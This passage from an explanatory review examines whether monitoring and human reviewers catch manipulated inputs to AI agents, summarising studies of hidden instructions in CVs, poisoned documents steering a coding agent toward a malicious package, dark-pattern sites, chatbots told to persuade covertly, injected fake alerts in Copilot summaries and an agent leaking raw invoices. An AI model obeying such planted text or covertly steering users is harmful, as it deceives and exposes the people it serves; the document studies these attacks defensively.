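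An alarm doesn't limit the damage until someone acts on it, but a rule that counts at most one failure per account would limit it immediately. The 100 false failures from one account would count as one, so if the honest reports all came from different accounts, the library's success rate would stay at about 98% instead of falling to 89%. The rule would also reduce the influence of an honest company that runs the library thousands of times a day, and it would fail against an attacker with enough accounts.

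Monitoring requires the operator to store detailed records and pay staff to investigate alarms. It also depends on the records being trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues present their checks in a position paper and do not measure how many attacks the checks would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

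## Whether people catch a manipulated recommendation

When a manipulated input gets past every automatic defence, a person may still have to approve the result. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, for example, asks its user before it places an order. But most reviewers see the agent's account of its work rather than the material it read, which contains many of the signs that something is wrong.

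### What the reviewer sees

If the agent in the noodle example reports only that it chose the highest-rated restaurant, at 4.9, the user won't learn that the listing also gave the genuine rating of 3.9. A summary can also leave out who made a claim, or the doubts that came with it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. Agents can also add true details that make a wrong answer look well researched, as in the false server diagnosis.

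The limit on detectors applies here too. Let *M* and *H* be the mixes of manipulated and honest inputs, and *S* the process that turns an input into a summary. Then

TV(*S*(*M*), *S*(*H*)) ≤ TV(*M*, *H*)

Summarising can hide differences between inputs but can't create them where none exist, so a reviewer who reads only summaries can't do better than one who reads the inputs with equal care. The exception is when the reviewer reading summaries knows something from elsewhere, such as which restaurants are good.

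People can still miss errors when they are shown everything an agent does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. Participants found the record long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

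People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. These were ordinary mistakes, but the same reasoning would fail badly against false inputs, because an agent with a false rating in its prompt can follow a reasonable process and still recommend the wrong restaurant.

### Deception through a trusted agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when someone has compromised their agent. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, without revealing that the study was about security. Every task contained an attack. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of job candidates. In another, poisoned documents led a coding agent to recommend a malicious software package.

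Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. With a single notice at the start, people noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%. With a reminder beside every answer, they noticed something in 20.0% of cases. With an alert that interrupted the task and required a response, they noticed something in 25.0% and correctly described the attack in 17.2%.

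The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web-search task, the rate of noticing rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In the task closest to a manipulated product recommendation, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price to favour one company. The rate there rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and a person would have had to look up the fares to catch the manipulation.

The group sizes are unclear because the text gives about 100 people per type of warning, while the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The percentages for single tasks fit the tables. If the tables are right, only about 20 people per task saw each of the stronger warnings. Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users, but with the basic notice the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, a gap that could be due to chance.

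Every task contained an attack, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would have suspected an honest agent. Someone who had just dismissed an alert might also report "something unusual" without having noticed anything on their own. The experiment is still the most direct evidence on manipulated inputs, because most of the attacks corrupted something the agent read or remembered. Five of the nine attacks used hidden instructions, and a plain false fact might leave even less for a person to notice.

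### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people watch an agent at work instead of working with its output. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, such as a preselected box or a hidden charge. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent, Operator, on the other eight. The supervision was simulated with recordings, which participants could pause or skip. Letting a recording continue counted as approval.

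Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% of the time when they acted as supervisors. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

Operator may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five. With supervisors, avoidance was at least 90.9% on those 11 designs and averaged 54% on the other five. People working alone averaged 33% on those five.

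Supervising the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. These participants had the manipulated page on their screen, whereas a reviewer who receives only a recommendation has even less chance to notice the options the agent passed over.

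### Promotion inside a conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured which books people choose when a chatbot favours some of them. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly designated one in five of the books offered as "sponsored". The last column below gives the average share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

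| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of those who faced open persuasion reported any bias. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and a similar share in every group kept it. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average, so the experiment measures influence rather than harm.

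In this study the operator's instructions caused the bias, and the chatbots used sales techniques that an agent misled by a false listing has no reason to use. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The neutral list is closer to a manipulated ranking. It changed few choices, and participants had almost no way to trace those changes.

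### Warnings and links to evidence

The "Sponsored" labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that chance could explain. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. A more specific warning may work better. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, a survey of 489 people, found that advice about the particular email a person was judging was more effective than general advice about fraudulent messages.

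Warnings can also reassure people. In the experiment with compromised agents, people who missed the attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards. One participant took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Links to sources have a similar drawback. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Adding references increased trust by about the same amount whether the references were valid or invented. Highlighting passages where the AI's confidence was low reduced trust, even when the display also marked high-confidence passages. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also found that random citations increased trust, but that trust was lower when people checked them.

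Checking a link exposes an invented source more easily than a planted one. If an agent recommends a restaurant because of a fake comment on Reddit, the link will lead to a real page that contains the recommendation. To catch the manipulation, the reader would have to ask who wrote the comment and whether anyone else agrees, and neither experiment tested whether people do this.

### The cost of a careful check

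*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how better evidence affects approvals and what drawbacks it has. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the file for the auditor, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

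Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The most detailed screen showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and its consequence, with links to the recorded steps behind it.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
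| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Restriction and stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance.

Unsafe requests would be much rarer in practice than in the experiment. If ten in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the most detailed screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals. It would also cause about 58 more refusals of safe requests and take nearly five more hours. The detailed screen could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for lunch orders.

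Reviewers might also stop reading requests if they rarely see an unsafe one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that 80 involved users who had switched to approving everything automatically instead of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

The screen also relied on a restriction the user had stated in advance. A false product rating does not break such a restriction, and the log would record the rating as it arrived.

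Making people take longer may not be enough either. The interrupting alert came closest to an enforced pause in these experiments, but it also included a warning, so its effect can't be credited to the extra time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose deliberated longer but tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. A pause probably helps only if the person has something to check and a way to check it.

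### Urgency passed on to people

A planted text can include a deadline, such as an offer that ends tonight or a server that needs repair within the hour. Agents respond differently to urgency cues, but an agent can repeat a deadline to its user even if the deadline didn't affect its own choice. The user then has a reason to cut short the check that might reveal the manipulation.

TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* describes research in which emails with hidden instructions made Copilot add alerts such as "Action Required" to its summaries. The alerts appear in the assistant's own panel, where a user may take them for genuine system notices. The article does not measure how people reacted.

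There is better evidence that time pressure makes people lean on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. One of their measures of reliance compares the expert's first estimate *I*, the AI's advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

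reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

It is 0 for an expert who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it completely. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% after the AI suggests 60% scores 0.5.

Participants relied more on the advice under the time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in about 7% of cases. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding less reliance on automation when time is short. The experimenters set the time limit, so participants did not have to judge whether the deadline was real.

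Other evidence is less direct. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), urgency was one of the two most effective lures for getting people to click a fraudulent link, but those people read the emails themselves. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they put finishing a task ahead of understanding the AI's output when time was short. In the supervision study, people avoided the urgency design every time, both alone and with Operator, so the study could not detect an effect. Self-reported stress made no difference to whether people noticed a compromised agent, though stress isn't the same as a deadline.

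The full sequence, in which an attacker plants a deadline, an agent repeats it and a reviewer checks less as a result, has therefore been argued for but not measured. Researchers could test it by adding a deadline to half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, then comparing how long reviewers spend and how many unsafe requests they approve with and without one. Some of the deadlines would have to be genuine, because a reviewer who ignores every deadline will sometimes lose a good offer or leave a real fault unrepaired.
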